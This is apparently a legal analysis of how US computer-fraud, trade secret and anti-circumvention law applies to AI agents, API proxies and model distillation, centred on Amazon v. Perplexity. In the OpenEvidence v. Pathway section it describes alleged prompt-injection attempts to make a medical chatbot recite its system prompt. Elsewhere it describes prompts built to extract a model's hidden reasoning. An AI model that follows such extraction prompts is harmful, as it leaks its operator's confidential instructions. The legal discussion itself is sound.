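Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit stayed the order that same month. The company argued that the only relevant access "was by users of the Comet browser, not by Perplexity" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). At the hearing on June 11, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction under a law written decades before such tools existed, according to *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026).

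Judge Milan Smith's August opinion vacating the injunction began with the text of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. "Whoever" means a person or a company, and Perplexity's Assistant is neither. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person." Either the user or Perplexity must therefore have accessed the computer.

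Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers directed where the Assistant went, so the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in a shopper's address. The court applied the idea from *Van Buren* that access means entering a computer system or a part of one. It agreed with Perplexity because Perplexity's computers had never entered Amazon's, while the user's browser had.

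The court explained that its own precedent, *Power Ventures*, was mainly about authorization, and that the judges there had assumed, without much analysis, that Power itself accessed Facebook. Power's systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. The court found a closer comparison in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 trial court case about a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant did more than that extension, but neither maker's servers contacted the website.

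*Power Ventures* therefore remains good law on revocation, but if a banned company returns, the provider must now show that the company itself accessed the model.

The court also relied on the rule of lenity, fearing that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an AI browser. But its holding that the user does the accessing makes the user the obvious person to sue. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against Comet's users. Most of them would have a good defense, because Amazon gave them their accounts.

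The reasoning on California law is harder to accept. Section 502 defines "access" to include instructing a computer and causing output from it, and it also covers a person who "causes" a computer to be accessed. A server that chooses each click seems to fall within that language. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that the definition was broader but held that the user was still the one who accessed the computer or caused the access. California courts have the final say on the statute and needn't follow this reading, so a provider that can keep its case in state court might do better there.

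Finally, the court weighed the harms. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product for a shopper, but the judges found this weak and abstract as evidence of irreparable harm. Amazon's cybersecurity concerns did not convince them either. Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology," according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

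### What the court did not decide

The court did not decide the question of authorization. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court also did not decide whether Amazon had shown the $5,000 loss it needed to sue. Because the appeal concerned only a preliminary injunction, Amazon can still try to prove different facts at trial.

The court limited its ruling to "access" under the CFAA, as applied to the Assistant and Amazon's site on the evidence it had. It did not say whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, and it noted in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users. According to Ropes & Gray, the claims that may survive include breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, such as a server). ZwillGen adds copyright and Digital Millennium Copyright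 Act claims.

The largest gap concerns more advanced systems, because the court expressly left open whether a developer with a different degree of control over its agent might itself access a website. Control is distinct from autonomy, though commentators tend to discuss them together. A coding agent on a user's laptop might decide for itself what requests to send, without its maker's knowledge or control. The agent is highly autonomous, but it would be hard to argue that its maker sent the requests. A company whose staff could direct many installed assistants toward a target would be in a much worse legal position, even if each assistant were quite simple. The CFAA requires intentional access, and control is better evidence of a company's intent than autonomy is.

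On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Amazon argued that the decision had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for powerful AI agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026) and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court denied the petition on September 10.

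Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court on September 21. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The accusation could still affect the CFAA question, because the August decision depended on Perplexity's servers having no direct contact with Amazon's. Proof of such contact would remove the main difference from *Power Ventures*.

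### Whether the ruling weakens control over entry

EFF called the decision right "as both a legal and technical matter." The court had praised EFF's explanation of how Comet works as the clearest it received. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and EleutherAI, an AI research group, supported EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). Mozilla has a clear interest in the question because every browser sends requests for its user. If the law treated the software's maker as the one accessing each site, a browser company could need permission from every site its users visit.

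The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* explains that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation. McCarthy, who had called the trial judge's order "a shockingly poor effort," thinks the Ninth Circuit replaced a bad precedent with a better one. He notes that the decision was narrow and that Perplexity might still lose on other claims.

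Amazon's best argument is that it did everything a site owner could reasonably do. It refused Perplexity by name more than once, yet it had no CFAA claim when Perplexity ignored the refusal. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson later argued that shopping agents should respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Goldman sees no easy answer. He grants that Amazon made its wishes clear and asks why the law shouldn't back them, but he also expects site owners to claim more power than they need. Amazon's motives were mixed, since it has its own shopping assistant and could lose advertising revenue if software does the browsing. Perplexity said the suit was an attempt to suppress a competitor.

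The decision weakens a site's control over the software its customers use, but a model provider loses less control than Amazon's complaints suggest. Structured access depends above all on deciding who may use the model, and every Comet shopper in the case had an account that Amazon had granted. Control over customers' software matters for pricing, as Anthropic's dispute with coding tools showed, but it matters less for safety. Filters on the provider's servers examine a request whether it comes from Claude Code or OpenCode, and the provider can still see the account behind it.

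Providers also benefit from the rule. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released agents that browse websites for their users. If a provider argued for a broad meaning of "access" against a toolmaker, a site could use the same argument to sue over the provider's own agent.

### Three designs compared

The Ninth Circuit ruled only on Comet and Amazon's store, so how the decision applies to hosted models has to be inferred. Who accesses a hosted model should depend mostly on which machine contacts the provider, whose credential the request carries, and who controls what is sent.

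| | Comet | Local tool, user's own key | Hosted wrapper, user's key | Reverse proxy, pooled keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that contacts the site or provider | User's | User's | Wrapper's | Proxy's |
| Credential | User's | User's | User's, but the wrapper holds it | Operator's pool |
| Control over requests | User sets the task, Perplexity's servers choose the steps | User, through software on the user's machine | Wrapper could send requests without the user | Operator picks the account and can alter the text |
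| Who probably does the accessing | User (the Ninth Circuit's forecast) | User (inference) | Wrapper (inference from *Power Ventures*) | Operator (inference) |

**The local tool.** A coding program on a subscriber's laptop, logged in to the subscriber's account, resembles Comet most closely. Its maker has an even better defense than Perplexity had, because the program may never contact the maker's servers. The subscriber is the one accessing the model and has permission, so probably nobody has violated the CFAA. Disguising the tool as the provider's own software should make little difference, because Perplexity also declined to identify its Assistant, and that did not change the court's view of who was accessing Amazon.

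The reasoning in *BrandTotal* leaves a gap that matters for distillation. Suppose a laboratory offers a free browser extension that copies Claude's answers from users' screens and sends them to the laboratory. The extension collects text that Anthropic has already delivered, so under that reasoning the laboratory has not accessed Anthropic's computers. Anthropic would have to rely on its contracts with the users, or on a claim that the laboratory induced them to break those contracts.

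A **hosted wrapper** asks users for their API key or login, stores it, and sends requests from its own servers. The credential is the user's, as it was with Comet, but the user's machine never contacts the provider. That is close to what Power did. If a court follows *Power Ventures*, the users' consent may protect the wrapper, but only until the provider sends it direct notice.

The wrapper's operator would reply that its server is as much the user's tool as Comet's Assistant, and that the server's location shouldn't decide a criminal question. This argument has some merit, because a person who reads email through a web service also hands over a login, and few people would say that the service is breaking into the mailbox. But the wrapper can act while its user is asleep, and the Ninth Circuit relied so heavily on direct contact between servers that the argument would probably fail there.

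A product's label is not enough to establish which design it uses. A tool that advertises "bring your own key" may still route every request through its maker's servers to add instructions or keep records. The provider can often tell from its own logs. For example, requests from a thousand customers that all arrive from one cloud company's addresses suggest a hosted service.

The reverse proxy resembles Comet least, because the operator's server contacts the provider with a key the operator supplies. The operator can also switch accounts partway through a conversation.

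An operator's lawyer could still borrow from Comet and argue that customers write every request and the server only passes them on. Goldman mentions a copyright case, *Cablevision*, that could help the operator. In that case, a cable company ran a remote recording service, and the court held that the subscribers who pressed the button made the copies. But Cablevision's subscribers were using a service the company ran on its own equipment, whereas a proxy's customers use the operator's credentials to reach someone else's service. Goldman recalls that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with buying software and, in his understanding, relayed their purchases through its own network addresses to avoid blocks. He isn't sure how that result fits with the Amazon decision. He expects courts to look more closely at what a software company does to help its users,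 and warns that this will make results inconsistent and defense expensive.

Direct contact cannot be the whole test for access, because hackers routinely send attacks through other people's machines and still access the target. A laboratory that uses a proxy communicates only with the proxy, so on a literal reading of the Amazon decision it never accessed Claude. The better reading for the provider is that a person who uses a tool to enter a computer has entered it. If a Comet shopper accesses Amazon through the Assistant, a laboratory that sends a million planned prompts through a proxy accesses Claude through the proxy. The CFAA does not limit access to one party per request, so a provider could sue both the laboratory and the proxy's operator, though it would still have to prove what the laboratory knew. By the same logic, the programmer in Shanghai would also be accessing Claude, and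 her main defense would be her lack of knowledge.

A proxy operator might try to avoid liability by giving customers a working login and a small program that sends requests from their own computers straight to the provider. The customer would then be the one contacting the provider, as with Comet. The operator would gain little, because the provider would see the customer's network address again, which would help it enforce region rules, and customers could copy the login and stop paying. Handing out logins might also expose the operator to the CFAA's separate offense of trafficking in passwords. The same risk applies to a reseller who rents one subscription to several people by giving them the password.

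When a licensed wrapper uses its own key and drops the usage policy, the wrapper is plainly the party accessing the model.

### What a provider can do about a tool on the user's machine

The most direct response is to block the tool, which doesn't require going to court. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the assistant could use what people shared from secure storage without seeing their passwords. If Muse uses customers' credentials from Meta's own servers, it is closer to the hosted wrapper than to Comet, and Amazon might have a better CFAA claim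 against Meta than it had against Perplexity.

Blocking is harder when a program does not identify itself. Websites traditionally list unwanted robots by name in a file called robots.txt, but Amazon had no name to list for Muse (Manic, 2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*). A model provider has more ways to block such programs. Every request carries a credential, and the provider can issue subscription logins meant to work only with its own program and watch for traffic that does not look like that program's.

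The message users see when a block takes effect is worth drafting carefully. Shoppers who used Muse saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" and that customers had agreed to those conditions. The notice reached the people bound by the contract as they were breaking it. A model provider can return a similar error message inside a coding tool, naming the rule and the account. A subscriber who then gets around the block will have trouble claiming that the rule was unclear, and the toolmaker will have trouble denying that it knew about the contract. The provider must prove that knowledge in a claim for interference.

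Contract terms can also reach a toolmaker that holds an API account. Anthropic could add a clause to its commercial terms that bars customers from distributing software that uses other people's subscriptions without permission. The clause would probably face a challenge under competition law, and it would be easier to defend if Anthropic also offered toolmakers a permitted route, such as paying the metered price.

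The provider can also act against the toolmaker's own use. Engineers have to test a tool against the real service, and when they do, their company is itself accessing the provider's computers. If the provider bans the company and its staff by name and the tests continue, the company is in roughly Power's position, whatever its customers do on their own machines. But the provider would be suing over much less traffic, and an order against testing would not stop people from using copies they already have.

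In theory, a provider could revoke an individual subscriber's permission completely and sue if that person came back. But the Ninth Circuit was plainly worried about criminal liability for people who use ordinary software, so a suit over a favorite coding tool would be an unattractive case to bring before it. Suspending the account or charging for the usage is cheaper than suing.

Before suing, the provider should find out what route the tool's requests take. It can install the tool on a test computer, record every connection it makes, and compare them with its own logs. If the tests leave doubt, it should also ask the court for early access to the toolmaker's server records. Amazon lost an appeal that depended on Perplexity's account of its own servers, and is now contesting that account.

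## Whether proxies and distillers take trade secrets

A provider that sues over a trade secret has to show what information the defendant obtained and how, but not who accessed its computers. The claim can also reach people who had no dealings with the provider, such as a company that buys a stolen secret with reason to know where it came from. The hard part is identifying a secret, because most proxy customers want only the model's answers, which the provider sells to anyone it accepts as a customer.

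### The federal test

The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), passed in 2016, lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court, and nearly every state has a similar law. The owner must prove that the secret exists, that the defendant misappropriated it and that it relates to interstate or foreign commerce. A hosted model easily meets the last requirement.

Almost any business or technical information can qualify as a trade secret if its owner takes "reasonable measures to keep such information secret" and the information is valuable because competitors do not know it and could not readily discover it by proper means.

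A defendant misappropriates a trade secret by acquiring it when he knows, or has reason to know, that somebody used improper means to get it. Using or disclosing a secret obtained that way is also misappropriation. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, spying, and breaking a duty of secrecy or persuading someone else to break one. The statute expressly excludes reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made, as when a locksmith buys a rival's lock and takes it apart.

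Misrepresentation counts as improper means, so a laboratory that opens accounts under invented names has probably used them. It is less clear that a customer who signs up honestly and then trains a competing model has used improper means. That customer has broken a promise, but not a promise of secrecy, since Anthropic lets its customers publish Claude's output. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* treats it as an open question whether breaking the terms of service turns reverse engineering into improper means. A federal judge in Los Angeles rejected a similar argument under California's statute in *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), where the software license banned reverse engineering.

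### What a proxy gets from the model

A provider could try to claim a model's weights, system prompt and hidden reasoning as trade secrets. The claim to the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, is the strongest. The system prompt consists of standing instructions that the developer adds to each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Many models work through a problem step by step before answering, and their developers hide some or all of that reasoning.

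| Information | Is it likely to be secret? | Does a proxy or its customer get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training methods | Yes | No |
| System prompt | Sometimes, though some companies publish theirs | Only if a user gets the model to recite it |
| Hidden reasoning | Probably, if the provider withholds it | Not normally, though some distillers try to extract it |
| Design of the safety filters | Yes, for the code and settings | Only what a user can infer by testing which requests pass |
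| Ordinary answers | Not individually | Yes |

The operator of a proxy running on stolen keys takes access and computing time, but learns no more about how Claude works than a paying customer would. The same is true of people who share a subscription, run a wrapper that ignores the usage policy, or use a forbidden coding tool with their subscription.

The CFAA fits a stolen key much better than trade secret law does, though the provider might argue that the key is itself a trade secret. The key is confidential, and the thief used improper means. But it is a random string whose only value is the access it gives, and in *State Analysis v. American Financial Services Association* (2009) a federal judge in Virginia refused to treat passwords as trade secrets for much that reason. Other judges have been more willing to let such claims proceed.

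A proxy may hold valuable secrets that belong to its customers, such as unreleased source code that the programmer in Shanghai pastes into a prompt. Her employer might have a claim against the proxy's operator, but Anthropic would not, because under the DTSA the right to sue belongs to the secret's owner.

Hidden reasoning is the most promising basis for a provider's trade secret claim against a distiller. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that developers can use a stronger model's reasoning to train their own, and that prompts designed to trick American models can still make them reveal it. Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting such reasoning. Sokhansanj agrees that the case would be different if distillers obtained full nonpublic reasoning, or the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, but he sees no evidence that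 they do. Google's figure counts attempts, so it does not refute him. To win, a provider would need to identify the hidden text the distiller obtained and show that it was not a summary or explanation written for the user.

### Forty-three million insurance quotes

The best precedent for treating ordinary answers as a trade secret involves Compulife Software, which maintains a database of life insurers' premium rates. The public could look up quotes on a website but could not see the database behind them. A group of competitors gained access partly by posing as licensees, according to Winston & Strawn's *Eleventh Circuit Rules That Scraping Publicly Available Data May Constitute Trade Secret* (2020). They also used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes from the public site in four days.

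The trial judge rejected Compulife's claim, reasoning in part that the quotes were public. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit vacated that ruling in *Compulife Software v. Newman*. It agreed that looking up quotes by hand would hardly ever count as improper means, but it noted that "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could." The court compared the bot to a plane used to photograph a secret visible only from above. Although no single quote was secret, a large enough collection could reproduce a protected part of the database.

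After a second trial, the judge found that the defendants had misappropriated the secret. The Eleventh Circuit affirmed in August 2024 and upheld joint liability, which let Compulife collect the whole award from any defendant (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman*, 2024). The award included punitive damages.

McCarthy (2020), in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, objected that the first appeal expanded liability for scrapers just as other appeals courts were narrowing it under the CFAA. Beck Reed Riden's article, by contrast, argues that a court could easily apply the ruling's reasoning to distillation. Anthropic's September figure for Alibaba, 151 million exchanges, is also more than three times the number of quotes the bot took.

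The comparison weakens because each quote the bot collected exposed another entry in Compulife's existing database, whereas a model composes each answer when asked rather than retrieving it from a stored table. The distiller also writes the questions. A distiller may be able to use millions of answers to train another model to behave like Claude, but that model will have different weights, and the distiller still will not know Claude's.

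*Compulife*'s reasoning about robots also applies poorly to an API. The court thought the company had given the public permission to look up only as many quotes as a human could. Anthropic sells its API for use by software and charges by volume, so a customer who sends a million automated requests is using it as intended. The argument is stronger against a distiller that ran pooled Claude subscriptions by script, because Anthropic's consumer terms generally forbid automated access.

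The means of acquisition also mattered in the 2024 opinion. The court accepted that scraping can be legitimate, but pointed out that the defendants had copied Compulife's code to make their queries work. Sokhansanj distinguishes the case partly on that ground. The case also arose under Florida's statute, whose definition of improper means lacks the DTSA's express exception for reverse engineering. A laboratory sued under the DTSA could rely on that exception, though its false accounts would make its conduct look less like ordinary study of a product.

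### Asking a model for its instructions

OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company, runs an AI service that answers doctors' medical questions. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, and Pathway's chief medical officer, Louis Mullie. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) accused Mullie of registering with a Florida medical professional's identification number, then using prompt injection to try to make the chatbot disclose its system prompt. In one message, he allegedly asked about a drug's side effects, told the chatbot to forget that, and asked what instructions it had been given. In another, he allegedly asked what medication to prescribe "so it answers questions like you," adding that medication meant instruction.

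OpenEvidence pleaded a DTSA claim along with claims under the CFAA, copyright's anti-circumvention rules, contract and unfair competition law. It distinguished prompt injection from benchmarking, which means testing how well a rival's product performs. It compared benchmarking to a soda maker buying a competitor's drink and tasting it, and prompt injection to sneaking into the factory for the recipe. The soda-tasting comparison would help a distiller, because it treats ordinary answers as something a rival may buy and study. The provider would answer that a distiller does more than study the answers, because it uses them in bulk to build a copy of the product.

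Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (June 2025) makes two main arguments against the trade secret claim. First, it argues that OpenEvidence had not identified a secret, because it called its system prompt a "blueprint" and a "crown jewel" but never described what was in it, even in a sealed filing. It adds that Anthropic publishes some of its own system prompts. Second, it argues that OpenEvidence had alleged only attempts. It describes the whole episode as one 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. Misappropriation under the DTSA requires acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, so a failed attempt does not give the owner a civil claim.

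Pathway also disputed the false identity allegation. It said that Mullie, a licensed Canadian physician with no American identification number, had registered under his own name, and that OpenEvidence's technical lead had opened a Pathway account while posing as a credentialed physician. The trade secret part of the motion did not argue that prompt injection was lawful reverse engineering, although JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* describes the defense that way. A future defendant could argue this, since an honest user who types into a chat box and reads the reply is examining a product through the interface its maker supplied.

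Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, describe how the dispute unsettles the rule about readily ascertainable information, since a user might obtain a hidden prompt by asking for it. They compare the prompt with conventional software, whose source code can remain secret after the company distributes the program. The comparison supports a provider's claim if its safeguards usually keep the prompt hidden. If a model repeats its instructions to anyone who asks, the provider will struggle to show either that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret or that competitors could not easily discover them.

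No judge decided these points. OpenEvidence amended its complaint in August 2025, then dropped the suit that October after Doximity, a larger medical technology company, bought Pathway. It dismissed the case without prejudice, so it could sue again, and planned to pursue the same allegations in a separate suit against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). A third suit, against Veracity Health, settled that month.

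The Doximity case went further, but without the trade secret claim, which OpenEvidence abandoned. 何 (2026) reports in *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* that Judge Richard Stearns allowed both sides' remaining claims to proceed in January 2026, including OpenEvidence's claims for computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment. The companies settled in October while still exchanging evidence. OpenEvidence may have had several reasons for dropping the trade secret claim, but its choice suggests that it found it easier to allege how its rivals gained access than what they took.

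A provider considering such a claim should first decide exactly which hidden text it will claim as a trade secret, and keep a copy of the version in use on the day of the attack. It should also preserve the model's replies, because the prompts alone prove only an attempt. In *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that the DTSA, unlike California's statute, does not require a plaintiff to describe its secrets in detail before the parties exchange evidence. That gives a provider in California some time, but it will still have to describe the secret precisely to win.

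xAI has also had trouble with trade secret claims. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco dismissed its suit against OpenAI for the second time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The company accused OpenAI of hiring xAI employees and encouraging them to take source code and other confidential information. Lin held that asking a new hire about past work was not the same as encouraging theft. xAI could not connect OpenAI to a wrongful taking even though source code is a far more conventional secret than a model's answers.

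### Whether distillation is theft

Public officials have used much stronger language than the case law supports. The White House memo of April 2026 accused foreign entities of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. A House bill titled the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act describes "the unauthorized acquisition of model capabilities" as a threat to national security. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities.

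The argument that distillation is theft starts with what the distilling laboratories gain. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. The worked examples used to refine DeepSeek's R1 model contained an estimated 6.4 billion. Beck Reed Riden's article contrasts a reported cost of more than $2 billion for developing GPT-5 with about $6 million in computing for R1's final training, which OpenAI alleges relied partly on ChatGPT's answers. The two costs measure different things, so comparing them exaggerates the saving, but few people doubt that copying a capability can be cheaper than inventing it.

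Some lawyers have tried to base a trade secret theory on that advantage. They argue that the secret is everything the model has learned, which its owner spent billions to develop and chose to offer only through a controlled service. On this view, a distiller uses the service to extract something the provider deliberately withheld, rather than taking apart a product it bought, because the provider never sold it the model.

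Sokhansanj replies that a distiller never enters the provider's internal systems and sees only what the model returns. He finds that no form of intellectual property fits. Distillation does not copy the model's code, so copyright in the code does not help, and distillation does not by itself practice a patented method. Ordinary answers are not trade secrets, he argues, because anyone with an account can get them. He adds that if every breach of a provider's terms were theft, the word would have no clear limit. Maldonado, who thinks the threat deserves a strong government response, agrees that answers are not trade secrets and expects providers to have difficulty proving how a set of answers produced a particular capability.

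Sokhansanj has the better reading of current law. Trade secret law protects information, not the money spent developing it, and it lets competitors learn what they can from a product on sale. Some distillers are not trying to learn how the stronger model works. CNAS describes laboratories using American models to remove errors from training data and to grade the work of the models they are training. A laboratory that uses Claude to grade its model's answers is probably breaching a contract, but the grades reveal none of Anthropic's secrets.

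His argument is weaker when the distiller seeks hidden material. Tricking a model into printing its concealed reasoning could satisfy every element of a DTSA claim, particularly if the distiller used false accounts. The provider could also have a conventional claim if an engineer left for a rival and took confidential research on which prompts get the best output from a model. Beck Reed Riden suggests that this research might be a trade secret even if every prompt sent with its help was permissible.

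Proof would be difficult in either case. Elon Musk testified that using other companies' models to check one's own is standard practice, and the records of such checks may look much like those of distillation, since both involve many structured requests and saved answers. The provider would need evidence from inside the rival's systems that the answers went into training. CNAS adds that measuring the answers' effect would mean training the same model twice, with and without them, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

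Treating distillation as trade secret theft would also expose people who did not distill anything. Suppose a start-up builds an app on a free model that a Chinese laboratory published, and later learns that the laboratory had distilled Claude. The start-up would not be liable under contract law, but under the DTSA it could be liable for using a secret once it had reason to know how the laboratory got it, and providers' public accusations might give it that reason. Providers may see this wider liability as the theory's main attraction. Sokhansanj fears it, and warns that if officials define distillation as trade secret theft for criminal cases and sanctions, the definition will spread into private lawsuits.

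A provider can avoid most of this debate by suing over the false accounts and saving the trade secret claim for a case in which hidden information got out. A weaker trade secret claim could also be expensive, because the DTSA lets a court order a plaintiff who sued in bad faith to pay the defendant's legal fees. Pathway complained that OpenEvidence was using its suit to demand a competitor's source code and internal communications.

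### When the DTSA reaches conduct abroad

Most of the laboratories Anthropic has named are in China, and American statutes normally apply only within the United States. But federal trade secret law also covers conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, permanent resident or American company, or if "an act in furtherance of the offense was committed in the United States."

The leading decision on that provision is *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera Communications* (2024), from the Seventh Circuit. Hytera, a Chinese manufacturer of two-way radios, hired engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who took thousands of confidential documents with them. Hytera used them to build competing radios, which it sold worldwide. It argued that Motorola could not recover under the DTSA for sales outside the United States.

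The court disagreed. It held that the provision on foreign conduct applies to private suits as well as prosecutions, and that Hytera had committed an act in the United States by marketing the radios at American trade shows, which was a use of the stolen secrets. Motorola could therefore also recover Hytera's profits from foreign sales. The court upheld $135.8 million in compensatory damages and $271.6 million in exemplary damages, which punish willful misconduct.

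A model provider with a real secret could make a similar argument against a foreign laboratory. If the laboratory's prompts drew hidden reasoning from a server in Virginia, the extraction may count as an act in the United States. Selling the resulting model to American customers would resemble Hytera's marketing at trade shows. CNAS notes that the big American cloud companies already offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. The Seventh Circuit's decision does not bind courts in California, but they would probably give it considerable weight.

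*Motorola* helps a provider only after it has proved a trade secret. Hytera had Motorola's documents and source code, but a foreign reseller of ordinary Claude access has no such material, so its American customers and servers make no difference to the DTSA claim. It can also be harder to prove where a model ran than where a trade show took place. Providers and their cloud partners run models in several countries, so a provider should check which data center answered the requests before relying on them as acts in the United States.

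## Anti-circumvention, fraud, trademark and trespass claims

Microsoft sued a network that had used stolen keys to reach its Azure OpenAI service. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) leads with the CFAA and adds six supporting counts: two under copyright's anti-circumvention rules, and one each for trademark, racketeering, trespass and interference with contract. Microsoft made no claim for trade secret theft or breach of contract. Supporting claims can reach people the CFAA misses, avoid its $5,000 loss requirement and increase the damages, but each has a requirement that a provider of hosted models may struggle to meet.

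### The copyrighted work behind an API key

Section 1201(a)(1) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids getting around a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Subsection (a)(2) forbids supplying tools or services that are designed mainly for that purpose, are marketed for it, or have little other commercial use. Subsection (b) concerns measures that limit what people do with a work once they have access to it. An API key controls access, so a provider would rely on subsection (a).

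The DMCA's ban on circumvention tools has become more valuable to providers since *Amazon v. Perplexity*. A toolmaker whose servers never contact the provider probably does not violate the CFAA, but it can violate section 1201(a)(2) of the DMCA just by supplying the tool. Anyone injured by a violation may sue, and may choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per act instead of proving a loss. Microsoft alleged at least 2,500 acts under each DMCA count, which would total $500,000 to $6.25 million per count.

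An anti-circumvention claim requires that the lock protect a copyrighted work. Microsoft named its own software as that work: the Azure APIs, the programs that route and process requests, and the filters that screen prompts and answers. Microsoft wrote that software, so ownership is no obstacle. The claim is difficult because even a customer with a valid key never sees the code and can only run the software and receive the answer.

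*Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004) both helps and hurts a model provider's anti-circumvention claim. Lexmark had programmed its printers to reject rivals' refilled toner cartridges, and argued that this controlled access to the copyrighted program inside the printer. The Sixth Circuit disagreed because anyone who bought a printer could read the program from its memory. That reasoning helps model providers, because users can't read a model directly from the provider's servers. But the court also contrasted the printer program with a video game, which puts copyrighted images on the screen when it runs. A model's answers usually have no human author, so running the model may produce nothing that copyright protects.

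In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), MDY sold a bot that played World of Warcraft for its users and evaded Blizzard's detection software. The Ninth Circuit held MDY liable under section 1201(a)(2) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act because the detection software controlled access to the live game, whose worlds and sounds players could experience only while connected to Blizzard's servers. A chatbot also works only while its user is connected to a server, but unlike a chatbot's output, the game's worlds were created by Blizzard's artists.

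The provider has few other works on which to base a claim. A proxy's customers do not normally obtain the system prompt or the weights, and training software, rather than a human author, set the weights. Some answers contain protected text, but it generally belongs to someone other than the provider.

### Two lawsuits over one lock

Google faced the last of these problems when it sued SerpApi in December 2025. SerpApi sells Google search results that it collects by disguising automated searches as ordinary visits. Google says it spent millions of dollars on SearchGuard, an anti-bot system, to stop such searches.

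On July 20, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the same Northern California federal court that heard the Meta and X cases, dismissed Google's DMCA claims. Search Engine Journal reports that she barred Google from repleading claims over results that contain no copyrighted content. Google could replead claims over results that include licensed pictures and text, but it had to show that the copyright owners had authorized SearchGuard. PPC Land's *Google's SerpApi case forces its licensing deals into the open* explains that, under the ruling, a license to display a picture does not by itself imply permission to restrict access to it.

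In its suit against SerpApi, Google amended its complaint in August to add terms from its licenses, but the judge dismissed the claims again on November 9. She rejected all four sources of permission that Google offered, including its license from Reddit and its own privacy policy, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Google had until November 30 to amend again, or the case would end permanently.

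Reddit did better in New York with claims over the same access control, SearchGuard. It sued SerpApi and Perplexity, which allegedly used SerpApi's tool to collect Reddit posts from Google's results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that Judge Paul Engelmayer let the claims under subsection (a) proceed on July 31. He found it plausible that copyright protects excerpts of several sentences, and that SearchGuard controls access to them even though anyone can read the same pages. He compared SearchGuard to a door that recognizes residents' faces and stays shut for strangers.

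Engelmayer distinguished Google's July loss because Reddit had described specific restrictions in its agreement with Google, while Google had mentioned only that it held licenses. Gonzalez Rogers later found that the Reddit license did not help Google, so the two judges now appear to disagree about what the same deal authorized. Both cases are at an early stage. Reddit also faces antitrust counterclaims over its arrangement with Google (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*).

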